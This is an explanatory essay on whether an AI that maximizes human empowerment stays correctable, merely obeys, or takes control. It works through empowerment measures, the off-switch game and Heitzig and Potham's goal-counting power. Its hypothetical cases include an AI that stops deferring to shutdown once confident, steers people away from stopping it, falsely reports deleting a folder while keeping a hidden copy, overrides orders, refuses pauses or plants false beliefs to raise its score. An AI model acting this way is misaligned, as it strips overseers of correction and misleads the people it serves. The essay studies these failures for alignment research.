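# Does an AI that maximizes human empowerment stay correctable, merely obey, or take control?

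## What empowerment measures, and what corrigibility, obedience and paternalism mean

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how far an agent's actions can determine what happens. Computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive that would lead simulated creatures and robots to seek situations with many effective options. Later researchers suggested that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could try to raise a human's empowerment instead of its own. An assistant with that objective, an empowerment maximizer, would unlock doors, clear obstacles and hand over tools without first working out what the person meant to do with them.

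Human empowerment is an appealing objective partly for safety reasons. A capable AI with almost any ordinary objective has a reason to resist correction, because it will usually achieve that objective better if it keeps running and its objective stays the same. Maximizing human power may be an exception, since the ability to stop a machine is a kind of power. How true this is depends largely on how the designers define power, and two definitions in the literature can rank the same pair of situations in opposite order.

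### Why some designers avoid inferring goals

The more familiar plan is for the assistant to learn what the person wants. In an assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the system starts out uncertain about the person's utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the person values them. It watches the person act, revises its estimate and helps accordingly. It has a reason to let the person switch it off, because an attempt to do so is evidence that it is about to do something the person doesn't want.

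Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this reason is fragile. The system follows a shutdown instruction only insofar as the instruction gives it information about which actions lead to valuable outcomes. In Carey's scenarios, the programmers misspecify the possible reward functions, and the system loses its incentive to follow the instruction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give a cruder example, in which designers tell a system to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction and trust that they can object if it does something alarming. The system will try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them, because it is uncertain only about the details of its goal.

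Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that people's goals change, that observed behavior is often consistent with several goals, and that predictions of goals remain uncertain. Their assistant is therefore goal-agnostic, meaning that it forms no belief about which goal a person has and values the person's ability to reach many possible ones. It still needs a list of goals that someone might have and a model of how a person would act on each. They call it a "working hypothesis" that such an assistant would be useful as well as safe, and they leave room for a compromise in which the system slowly learns to give more weight to more likely goals.

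### Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's definition

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv sought to replace utility functions that engineers design and tune case by case. A bacterium does well near sugar, a chimpanzee with high status, and a person with money. They argued that each of these advantages brings more options. Counting the available actions does not capture this, since several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions, so they used a measure from information theory.

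The idea is to treat a person's action as a message and the resulting state as the signal that arrives at the other end. Write A for the action and S for the state. The mutual information between them is

MI(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ],

where the sum runs over all actions a and states s. It gives the average number of bits that someone who sees only the outcome learns about the action. The value depends on p(a), how often the person takes each action. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest value that any distribution of actions could produce, and this is empowerment:

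E = max over p(a) of MI(A; S).

In the 2005 version, A is a sequence of n actions and S is the agent's sensor reading after the sequence, so influence that the agent cannot perceive is not counted. In work on assistants, S is usually the state of the world.

A person in a powered wheelchair has one button for the east room and one for the west room. If they press each button half the time, their location reveals which button they pressed. That is 1 bit of information, the most that any distribution of presses can give, so their empowerment is 1 bit. If they always go east, their location transmits no information, but their empowerment is still 1 bit. A later introduction, also titled *Empowerment* (2013), stresses that the measure concerns what an agent could do, and that the distribution that achieves the maximum need not resemble what the agent does. If an assistant then unlocks a door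 to two more rooms, there are four distinguishable outcomes, and the person's empowerment rises to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Doubling the options adds 1 bit whatever the new rooms contain.

Unreliable equipment lowers the score. If the chair in the two-room example drives to the wrong room 10% of the time, someone who finds the person in the east room can't be sure which button they pressed. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. It falls to zero if the chair picks a room at random. But if the chair *always* drives to the opposite room, capacity is still 1 bit, because the outcome still identifies the button.

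### Influence over things that nobody wants

The calculation doesn't refer to anything the person might care about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this with a small example. A person has four possible goals and three time steps, and the assistant can set up the environment in one of two ways. In the first, the person controls seven switches that have no bearing on any of the goals, and every route to a goal is closed. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are eight options per step and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the switches don't work and the routes are open. The person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never reach one, which makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits.

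An assistant that maximizes empowerment picks the board. The person then has 9 bits of influence but cannot achieve any of their goals, whereas the alternative would have let them achieve whichever they liked. Adding switches or time steps can make the gap arbitrarily wide. The example is artificial, and a real assistant would seldom face such a clean choice, but most of the influence available in a rich environment is over things that matter to nobody, because people care whether a room is clean and hardly ever about the position of each dust particle.

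### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham's alternative, goal-counting power, starts from the goals. A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. Let C(g) be the person's capability to attain it: the probability that they would reach g if they pursued it, with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. In full, C is 1 in a state where the goal already holds, 0 in a final state where it does not, and otherwise γ times the average value of C one step later. The individual score is then

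I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

with the sum running over all possible goals. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty and without delay gets log₂ k bits, the same as before, so the two reliable rooms give 1 bit and the four reliable rooms give 2.

The exponent ζ (zeta) rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, motivate it by comparing a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses. The second person can pursue four outcomes, each with a 50% chance of success. If ζ were 1, the two people would have equal power, since 4 × ½ = 2. With any larger ζ, the first has more power, which seems right. Heitzig and Potham choose ζ = 2 for symmetry. If k outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, the score is then −log₂ k, the exact negative of the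 score for complete control over k outcomes. This choice rests more on elegance than on ethics, and their axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1.

For the faulty wheelchair, we can ignore discounting by setting γ = 1. Heitzig and Potham keep γ below 1, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow γ = 1 over a fixed number of steps. Each room is attainable with probability 0.9, so I = log₂(0.9² + 0.9²) = log₂ 1.62, or about 0.70 bits. With γ = 0.99 and a single step, the result would be 0.67 bits.

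| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-counting power (bits, ζ = 2, γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, everything works | 1 | 1 |
| Four rooms, everything works | 2 | 2 |
| Two rooms, chair goes wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Two rooms, person presses the wrong button 10% of the time | 1 | 0.70 |
| Choice between two coin tosses over four rooms | 1 | 0 |
| Two rooms, chair picks at random | 0 | −1 |

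These figures leave out the corridor as a goal, as Heitzig and Potham do when they compare the measures. The person is already in the corridor, so counting it would keep the score from falling below zero.

The fourth row matters most for an assistant. Empowerment measures what follows from the button that was pressed, so a slip of the finger leaves the score at 1 bit. Goal-counting power starts from what the person was trying to do, so C is the same whether the chair or the finger was at fault. It therefore needs a model of how people behave. The 2025 paper sketches a model in which a person acts partly out of habit and partly by deliberate but imperfect choice, with a parameter β for how dependably they pick the better option. This accounts for bounded rationality, the fact that people make mistakes, have limited information and cannot weigh unlimited options.

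In Heitzig and Potham's model, a longer menu can leave a person with less power. Someone who wants one particular item out of k picks it with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). For ζ = 2, power is greatest with about e^β − 1 items, which is 19 when β = 3. That menu gives the person 2.4 bits of power, while a menu of 100 items gives only 1.5 bits, even though empowerment rises to 6.6 bits.

The goal-based measure has its own weakness. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list which splits some goals more finely than others distorts the score. If the list contains fifty ways of sitting in the east room and only one entry for the west room, the assistant will protect access to the east room and largely neglect access to the west room. Someone has to write the list or derive it from data about people in general, so it can be wrong, and so can the behavior model.

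Empowerment and goal-counting power are related, but a designer who replaces one with the other changes what the assistant will aim for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, made every outcome a possible goal and assumed perfectly rational people, conditions that favor agreement between the measures. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that always rises and falls with goal-counting power (computed with ζ = 1). The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

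### Corrigibility, obedience and paternalism

An assistant's principals are the people whose instructions and corrections it ought to accept. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a corrective intervention. They list four minimum conditions. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems, which must also be corrigible.

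They also wrote a stricter version for a shutdown button. The system's utility function must make it shut down when someone presses the button, give it no incentive to prevent the press, give it no incentive to cause the press, ensure that any subordinate systems it builds also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise let it work normally. They knew of no function that met all five requirements. Soares and colleagues focus on removing incentives rather than adding prohibitions because a clever system with an incentive to resist will search for whatever a prohibition failed to cover.

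Obedience, doing what one is told, is a narrower property. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define it for shutdown as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, meaning that if the human asks for shutdown (H = 0), the system is certain to shut down (S = 0). In their running example, a chatbot rewarded in training for long conversations could honor every request to stop and still steer each conversation so that the request never comes. They therefore add two requirements. The system must ensure that the human is vigilant, asking for shutdown whenever letting the system continue would be worse for them. It must also be cautious, so that stopping it does not itself do harm. Otherwise it could make shutdown so harmful that people would not switch it off. Carey and Everitt admit that some manipulation remains possible even then. For instance, a system could cure cancer while talking people into giving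 it more computing power.

For orders other than shutdown, literal obedience means following the words of an order even when the speaker made a mistake or would object to the result. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices, or with the options available to them, for their own good and without their consent. Because paternalism includes interfering with the available options, an assistant can follow every order it receives and still be paternalistic if it has arranged beforehand which orders the person can give.

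Suppose someone tells their assistant to delete an old folder, believing it contains only duplicates, but it holds the only copies of ten years of family records. A literally obedient assistant deletes the folder. A corrigible one can mention that there are no other copies and ask whether to go ahead. If the person says yes, it deletes the folder, and if they switch it off instead of answering, it shuts down. A paternalistic assistant reports the folder as deleted but keeps a hidden copy, or has already removed the delete command because people regret using it. The person may well be grateful one day, but they no longer decide what happens to their files, and if the assistant kept a hidden copy, they don't know they have lost that control.

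Heitzig and Potham expect their design to show all three behaviors to some degree. It would ask for confirmation and eventually obey. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, γ = 0.99, and the assistant considers only this person's present power. If it obeys immediately, each goal has a discounted chance of 0.891 of being achieved. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, the chance rises to 0.964. A second confirmation would lower it to 0.958 because of the delay, so the assistant asks only once. A maximizer of channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity doesn't account for mistaken orders. Heitzig and Potham also suggest, without a formal analysis, that an assistant that cares about people's later power would hand over the means of self-harm only if it thought the person would most probably not use them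 that way. Withholding them without the person's consent is paternalism in the sense just given, even if it is reasonable in the particular case.

An empowerment maximizer might respond in three ways when someone tries to switch it off, gives it a harmful or mistaken order, or wants to use up their own options. It might stay correctable, because the ability to stop and redirect the assistant is part of the power it works to increase. It might follow orders literally, because people's actions determine outcomes most fully when the machine does exactly what they say. Or it might quietly take control and decide which options people have, because it computes the score and arranges the world to raise that score. An argument for one of these responses may hold for Klyubin's measure but fail for Heitzig and Potham's, or hold for an assistant that looks one step ahead but fail for one that plans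 over a lifetime.

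## The case that an empowerment maximizer stays correctable

Suppose a person can bring about 2 outcomes alone, and can choose among 16 with an assistant that reliably does what they ask. Ignoring delay, they have 1 bit of power without the assistant and 4 bits with it, on either measure. If the assistant stops taking requests and carries out a task it has already chosen, the person has at most the 1 bit they started with. The assistant is as capable as before, but it no longer adds to the person's power because they can't affect how it acts.

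The core of the case for correctability is that an empowerment maximizer, unlike a system with an ordinary objective, loses score when it shuts its operators out. In this example it loses 3 bits. The loss grows with the assistant's abilities. An assistant that could deliver any of 1,024 outcomes on request would lose 9 bits by ignoring the person. So the incentive to remain open to direction should be strongest in the most capable systems, which people have most reason to worry about.

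It's less clear that the incentive lasts, because the assistance-game argument for deference relies on the machine's uncertainty about what people want, and that uncertainty can disappear.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models shutdown as a game between a person and a robot. The robot tries to maximize the person's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act immediately without oversight, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed, which yields U, or switch it off, which yields 0.

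A rational person who knows what the action is worth lets the robot proceed when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. By waiting, the robot gets the good cases and avoids the bad ones. Its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the person lets it proceed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

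For example, a robot might be about to book a non-refundable holiday. The trip is worth 10 if the person wants it and −20 if they don't, and the robot is 80% sure that they do. Booking immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot asks first, a rational person will turn down a trip they don't want. The robot therefore asks, because that raises the expected value to 0.8 × 10 = 8.

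The robot asks only because the person's decision carries information about U. If people pressed off switches at random, the robot would gain nothing by letting them switch it off. The person also has to be reasonably good at deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the child can't judge whether the car is doing it, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

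### When the robot has learned enough

The toddler case points to an objection that researchers call the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because it can learn from the person's decision, but it also learns from everything else the person does. The better it can predict what they want, the less it learns when they press the switch. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has this reason to defer.

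Suppose the holiday robot becomes 99% sure that the person wants the trip. Booking immediately is now worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so the incentive to wait has fallen from 4 to 0.2. If the person were perfectly rational, it would never fall below zero. But suppose the person makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, canceling a trip they want or approving one they don't. At 80% confidence, waiting is worth 7.4 and booking is worth 4, so the robot still waits. At 99%, waiting is worth 9.4 and booking is worth 9.7, so the robot books without asking, as it would at any confidence above about 97.4%.

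Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for a robot that is certain of the person's preferences, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational. Nalisnick, in *The Off-Switch Problem*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam, derives the same result for an action that the robot is sure is worth U > 0. The incentive to wait is then U(π − 1), where π is the probability that the person lets the robot act, so it is negative if there is any chance that the person will stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, with a boundedly rational person, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't solve the problem by making the robot very unsure of everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it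 is of little use.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a robot that really knows what people want needs an off switch. It could know someone's utility function exactly but lack a fact about the world that the person has, and so choose something the person knows to be disastrous. The robot's confidence may also be misplaced, as in Carey's examples of programmers who misspecify the possible reward functions. In both cases, people badly need to be able to stop a robot that no longer defers to them.

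### An assistant that never learns the goal

Goal-agnosticism is meant to prevent this by removing the updating. Heitzig and Potham's score doesn't include any estimate of how likely the person is to have each listed goal, so there is no such estimate to update.

Suppose the wheelchair in the two-room example reaches whichever room its user chooses 95% of the time. The assistant could retune the chair so that it always reaches the east room, whichever room the person chooses. The person has gone east on 98 of the last 100 mornings. An assistance-game robot that therefore puts the probability that they want the east room at 98% expects 95% of trips to succeed with the present settings and 98% after retuning, so it retunes the chair. The goal-agnostic assistant scores the present settings at log₂(0.95² + 0.95²), or about 0.85 bits, and the retuned chair at log₂ 1 = 0. It keeps the present settings,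 and would do so no matter how often the person had gone east.

The same comparison favors an assistant that takes direction. An assistant that drives wherever the person asks serves both possible goals, while one that always drives east serves only one. Evidence about the person's habits doesn't change this, because with ζ = 1 the score ranks situations by the average chance of success over all listed goals, equally weighted. In this respect the assistant acts like a robot in the off-switch game whose initial uncertainty never shrinks.

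This addresses only half of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute deference to uncertainty about a person's preferences and the assumption that the person acts on them effectively. A goal-agnostic assistant has something like this uncertainty, but it can still become very confident that the person handles the controls badly. Its model of their behavior then lowers C for every goal that depends on those controls, so the controls add little to the person's goal-counting power, just as a switch would add little to a toddler's.

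The approach also relies on some strange hypotheticals. The assistant has to consider how the person would act on each of many goals, most of which they will never have. It's hard to say how someone who valued paperclips instead of love would behave, or what a sensible assistant would do on meeting such a person. If the assistant imagines that an outside intervention has just changed the person's goal, its best policy might be to wait for a sudden, inexplicable change and then pursue the new goal single-mindedly. One can reply that treating somebody as an agent already involves imagining them with other goals, so these cases may be no more artificial than other counterfactuals. In Heitzig and Potham's framework, the designers supply a model of how people behave given each goal, so whoever builds that model has to deal with the difficulty.

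### Goals that change

People also change their minds. If there is a 2% chance each day that a person's goal changes, a robot that identified it perfectly today has only about a 55% chance of still being right in 30 days. Heitzig and Potham say that assistance games require a true utility function that the robot can identify, whereas their own framework allows goals to change at any time. This advantage is limited, because the designers of an assistance-game robot could include such changes in its model, which would make it uncertain again. But they would have to get the rate and direction of change roughly right. The goal-agnostic assistant protects the person's ability to redirect it without forecasting what they will want next.

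Heitzig and Potham's long-term score strengthens this incentive because it counts a person's power at every later step as well as when someone gives an order. With the adjustable exponents set to 1 and no discounting, each step adds a penalty of 2^(−I), where I is the person's power in bits at that step, and the assistant tries to keep the total low. Two bits of power in each of two periods give a penalty of ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. Four bits followed by none give 1/16 + 1, or about 1.06. Both total four bits, but the assistant prefers the even split, so it has a reason not to increase the person's power today in a way that makes the assistant impossible to redirect tomorrow. Heitzig and Potham also expect it to hesitate before an irreversible action, because waiting leaves the person able to decide for longer.

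### Corrigibility as a by-product

Based on considerations like these, Heitzig and Potham claim that corrigibility, following social norms and making commitments all "emerge rather than being imposed separately". They derive a single objective and expect these behaviors to follow from maximizing it softly, which means favoring higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one.

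Nalisnick shows why imposing corrigibility is awkward. An agent rewarded for shutting down on command will try to get people to shut it down if the reward is too large, and will avoid shutdown if the reward is too small. Utility indifference adds a correction that makes shutting down and continuing to run equally valuable to the agent when it makes its first decision. The agent then makes that decision as if nobody could shut it down, and a vigilant person has to inspect the decision every time. An empowerment maximizer would not need such balancing, because it would have a positive reason to keep people in control.

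An empowerment maximizer could stay correctable by making commitments. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham have the assistant assume that people expect the worst action it has not publicly ruled out. They chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism. A person who expects the worst won't rely on an unlabeled button, so the assistant can increase that person's power by labeling its buttons properly or by promising to respond to certain commands in specified ways. A promise to stop on request would fit this pattern.

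However, the formal result on commitments doesn't establish that the assistant would make that promise. Heitzig and Potham prove that an assistant that always takes the highest-scoring action, paired with a perfectly rational person, does at least as well by committing itself to the policy that would have scored best without commitments. This commitment makes the assistant predictable, but if the policy includes ignoring some requests to stop, the assistant will ignore them.

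Heitzig and Potham also use "corrigible" more narrowly than Soares and colleagues do. In their list of expected behaviors, they describe corrigibility as asking for confirmation and hesitating before irreversible changes, not as tolerating shutdown or avoiding manipulation. They acknowledge that their assistant might sometimes refuse a pause or its own destruction, and that it might give people false beliefs about one another's behavior when true beliefs would leave those people less able to reach their goals. The assistant would do these things only when doing so raised the score, and Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this behavior is undesirable. Potham has also worked with Max Harms on the more direct approach of making corrigibility itself the target.

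Getting correctability indirectly, by having an AI maximize human empowerment, may still be more robust than aiming for corrigibility itself. Corrigibility requires a goal-directed system to accept interference that it would normally have reason to resist, so the concept may be hard to preserve as the system becomes more capable. Such a system can pursue empowerment as it would any other goal, and that concept might stay well defined for longer.

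The first of two objections to this hope is that an assistant could give someone a control panel for the whole world that they aren't clever enough to operate. They could technically do anything, but almost any combination of buttons they were likely to press would produce something useless. This is a strong objection to channel capacity but a much weaker one to goal-counting power, which allows for bounded rationality.

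The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a superintelligent system might persuade a person to value only power. The person would still be free and able to give power up, but never would. Empowerment measures what someone could do if they had other goals, so it doesn't detect that the system has changed the goals they do have. Empowerment may be more robust than corrigibility, but it too becomes fragile when the system can change the person's goals.

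### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a related standard in 2020, which he called non-obstruction. The presence of the AI should leave people no worse off for any goal in a wide set. If V_g(on) is how well people would do with goal g when the AI is running, and V_g(off) is how well they would do without it, the requirement is

V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off) for every g in the set.

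This helps explain why correctability is worth having. An AI that commits to one goal and resists correction will fail the test for most of the others. An AI that accepts correction is much more likely to pass, because people whose goal it has misread can redirect it or switch it off before it makes them much worse off. The designers only need to know that people's goal is in the set, not which goal it is.

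Turner's non-obstruction standard and the empowerment objective both cover many possible goals, but an empowerment maximizer can violate non-obstruction. For example, a person might have a 50% chance of attaining each of three goals without the AI. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂ 0.75, or about −0.4 bits. The AI could raise this score to 1 bit by making two of the goals certain and the third impossible. Anyone who wanted the third goal would then be worse off than if the AI had never been built. Because the score sums over goals, gains on some can offset losses on others, which non-obstruction does not allow. However, an AI that does nothing satisfies non-obstruction, so the standard works better as a limit on a useful system than as its objective. Heitzig and Potham mention that their own score could also serve as a limit, for instance by requiring that long-term power never fall below its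 starting level, though they warn that there might be no way to satisfy such a rule. The rule would also constrain only the total, so it would not protect each goal separately.

### How much the score rewards the power to stop

The opening example showed that being able to redirect an assistant can be worth many bits, but being able only to stop it is worth far less. If a person can already choose among 16 outcomes, a stop button adds one more, in which the assistant does nothing. Their power rises from log₂ 16 to log₂ 17, or by 0.09 bits.

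A stop button matters mainly when the assistant has gone wrong, so how much it adds to the score depends on how likely the assistant thinks that is. Suppose a failed assistant would leave the person with 0 bits if they couldn't stop it, and with the 1 bit they have alone if they could. Heitzig and Potham's method of averaging over uncertain futures gives extra weight to bad ones. With the exponents again set to 1 and only one future moment, the button adds about 0.56 bits to the long-term score if the assistant assumes a 10% chance of failure, and about 0.10 bits if it assumes 1%. If it assumes it can't fail, this part of the button's value disappears.

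Confidence can therefore undermine deference here too. Goal-agnosticism doesn't prevent this, because the assistant is confident about its own reliability, not about the person's goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest forcing the assistant to assume a small probability that it will start acting at random, or even start minimizing people's power. They present this as an additional tweak, so the objective alone would not provide this protection. The assistant would also have to weigh the value of the button against the help people would lose if they pressed it while the assistant was working well. The case for correctability holds only if the designers' measure of human power, together with the assistant's beliefs about its own failures, makes the power to stop it worth more than that lost help.

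## The case that it reduces to literal obedience

An assistant adds most to a person's power when it reliably does what they ask. This keeps the person in charge, but it may also leave the assistant no room to question an order. If the empowerment score rises when the person's words determine what happens and falls when the assistant acts on its own judgment instead, the highest-scoring assistant carries out every order as given, including mistaken ones.

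Heitzig and Potham come close to stating this when they remark that an assistant maximizing a discounted version of channel capacity "would obey right away" instead of asking for confirmation. They do not prove the broader conclusion that channel capacity penalizes second-guessing in general, which is an inference from the definition. That conclusion also needs qualifying, because an assistant can earn the maximum score while doing nothing that the person's words describe.

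### The person and the assistant as one system

The argument that maximizing empowerment reduces to literal obedience treats the person and the assistant as a joint human-AI system that acts on the world. There are two ways to measure this system's empowerment, and only one supports the argument.

The first takes the person's command X as the input and the outcome S as the output. Everything in between, including the assistant's decisions, is the channel. If π(a|x) is the probability that the assistant responds to command x with action a, then

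p(s|x) = Σ π(a|x) p(s|a),

and the score is the capacity of that channel, the maximum over p(x) of MI(X; S). The assistant's policy now plays the same part as the motor of the wheelchair in the earlier examples. An assistant that responds unpredictably adds noise, and one that ignores the person reduces the capacity to zero.

The second way takes the person's command and the assistant's action A together as the input. The information they jointly pass to the outcome splits into two parts:

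MI(X, A; S) = MI(X; S) + MI(A; S | X).

The first part is the person's influence. The second is the information the assistant's action adds for an observer who already knows the command. Suppose there are 16 possible outcomes. If the assistant delivers whichever one the person names, the first part is 4 bits and the second is 0. If it ignores the person and picks an outcome itself, the first part is 0 and the second can be 4. The total is 4 bits either way, so it can stay the same even if the person loses all their influence. An assistant that maximized this total would have a reason to acquire better tools for the pair, but no reason to let the person direct them.

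*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) makes the related point that when a robot and a human share an environment, control over any one variable in it is limited, so if one of them has complete control of the variable, the other has none. In one of the paper's simulations, the robot's empowerment starts to drop in the same area around the human where the human's influence over the robot rises. A designer who only added up the control held by both would not see which of them had it.

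### Four commands and four outcomes

On the first reading, the pressure toward obedience is easy to calculate. Suppose an assistant operates an automatic door with four positions, and the person can say "open", "half-open", "close" or "lock" to request the matching one. If each command leads to its own position, the capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Suppose the assistant has noticed that this person sometimes locks themselves out, so it treats "lock" as a slip and closes the door without locking it. Two commands now have the same result, which leaves only three distinct outcomes. Second-guessing the person has therefore reduced the capacity to at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, a loss of 0.42 bits.

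Overriding "lock" less often reduces capacity by less, but any overriding reduces it. If the assistant overrides "lock" half the time, the capacity is about 1.70 bits, and if it does so one time in ten, about 1.89. Capacity takes no account of mistaken orders, so overriding lowers it even when the assistant is right that the order was a slip and prevents a lockout.

Asking a question before obeying doesn't change the score if the person can still bring about all four positions after answering and the score depends only on where the door ends up. Discounting then favors immediate obedience, because influence that arrives later counts for less. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a discounted measure of this kind, based on how much the person's present action influences the states that follow.

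They also offer a reason to think that such an assistant would be useful. Assume that the person's reward function is equally likely to favor any state, and that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that nobody gets permanently stuck in one part of it. Then, for a long enough horizon, the assistant's empowerment objective gives a lower bound on the square of the person's own objective, so an assistant can serve people without working out what they want. However, the result assumes that the person, in pursuing their own reward, already acts appropriately for whatever the assistant is going to do, which may not be true of a real person facing an unfamiliar machine.

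### Why "open" need not mean open

An assistant's capacity score falls when two commands have the same result, but an assistant can disobey without lowering its score. If it never locked the door but sounded an alarm whenever the person said "lock", it would still produce four distinguishable outcomes and score 2 bits.

Even if the four door positions are the only possible outcomes, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign a different position to each command. All 24 score 2 bits, but "open" opens the door in only 6 of them, and in 9 no command produces the position it names. This is called the relabeling problem. Capacity is the same under any one-to-one swap of the commands, so it doesn't distinguish an assistant that follows the meaning of an order from one that follows a private code.

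*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a keyboard. If someone shuffles the keys at random, each key still types one character, so the typist has as much influence over the text as before, but the new layout is probably much harder to use. All of the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ possible layouts of 26 letter keys score the same by this measure, including the familiar one.

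Goal-counting power does distinguish between the assignments, because it starts from what the person is trying to do. Suppose the person expects the ordinary meanings, has one try, and might want any of the four positions. With ζ = 2, no discounting, and goals that already hold excluded, the scores are as follows.

| Commands that do what they say | Number of assignments | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-counting power (bits) |
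|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 9 | 2 | −∞ (no goal attainable) |

The AI uses the words' ordinary meanings here only because the model of the person includes what that person expects the words to do. Without that model, "obedience" means only responding consistently.

An instruction leaves much unsaid, even when an assistant knows the ordinary meaning of its words. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how hard it is to tell a task-following system both what to do and everything it should *not* do. Someone who says "open the door" doesn't add that the assistant shouldn't break the lock. Goal-counting power can help if the list of possible goals contains both "the door is open" and "the door is open and undamaged". An assistant that breaks the lock then serves only the first goal and scores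 0 bits, while one that turns the handle serves both and scores 1 bit. But this works only because someone put the second goal on the list.

### Obedience without language

Salge and Polani wanted a formal substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human or allow one to come to harm, the second requires it to obey orders that don't conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself when the other two allow. They argue that robots can't apply such rules reliably because words like "harm" are ambiguous even to lawyers. They propose three measures of empowerment instead. A robot that maintains the human's empowerment roughly follows the first law, and one that maintains its own empowerment roughly follows the third.

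For the second law, Salge and Polani use human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. It measures how much the human can affect what the robot perceives, including the robot's own position. In one simulation, the robot stops automatically if the human comes within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment is highest in a ring around the human at about that distance, because there the human can stop the robot or let it run by taking a step. A robot that maximizes the measure tends to stay where people can influence it, whether or not that is physically close. They call this "operational proximity".

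In another simulation, the robot copies the human's movements whenever it can see them. Transfer empowerment is then high wherever the robot can see the human clearly and is outside the shutdown distance. The human's influence passes through the robot's decisions, so the robot can increase that influence by reacting more predictably. People could learn these reactions, use their movements as "proto-gestures" to steer the robot, and eventually build up a sort of command language.

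Salge and Polani acknowledge the relabeling problem, though not under that name. They note that the calculation doesn't depend on how the robot matches its actions to the human's, provided that it responds consistently. They accept this because people can learn the code. That seems reasonable for a robot that moves left or right in a room, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds. It's less reassuring when someone asks an assistant to delete a folder, because they would have to learn what "delete" does by trying it.

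Transfer empowerment also measures influence over the robot, which may be of little use to the person. A robot could raise it by answering each of the person's gestures with a different elaborate dance. Salge and Polani expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment, and they want to keep the two separate so that designers can prioritize human empowerment. The two would be identical if the human and the robot could both sense the whole environment.

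### Interfaces that learn from use

One way to choose among the 24 assignments is to test them on people. Reddy, Levine and Dragan built a system that learns to translate a user's signals, such as mouse movements or hand gestures, into a machine's actions. Nobody tells the system what the user is trying to do or whether it has succeeded. They compare this to understanding an alien who wants something done but shares no language with us.

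Their key assumption is that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. They therefore add two quantities: how much the current situation reveals about which command the user will give, and how far that command determines what happens next. If x is the command, s the state before it and s′ the state after it, the sum simplifies to

H(x) − H(x | s, s′),

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The first term rewards a wide range of commands. Without it, an interface could score well by frustrating users until they gave the same command every time. The second term penalizes interfaces that make it hard to work out from the result which command the user gave.

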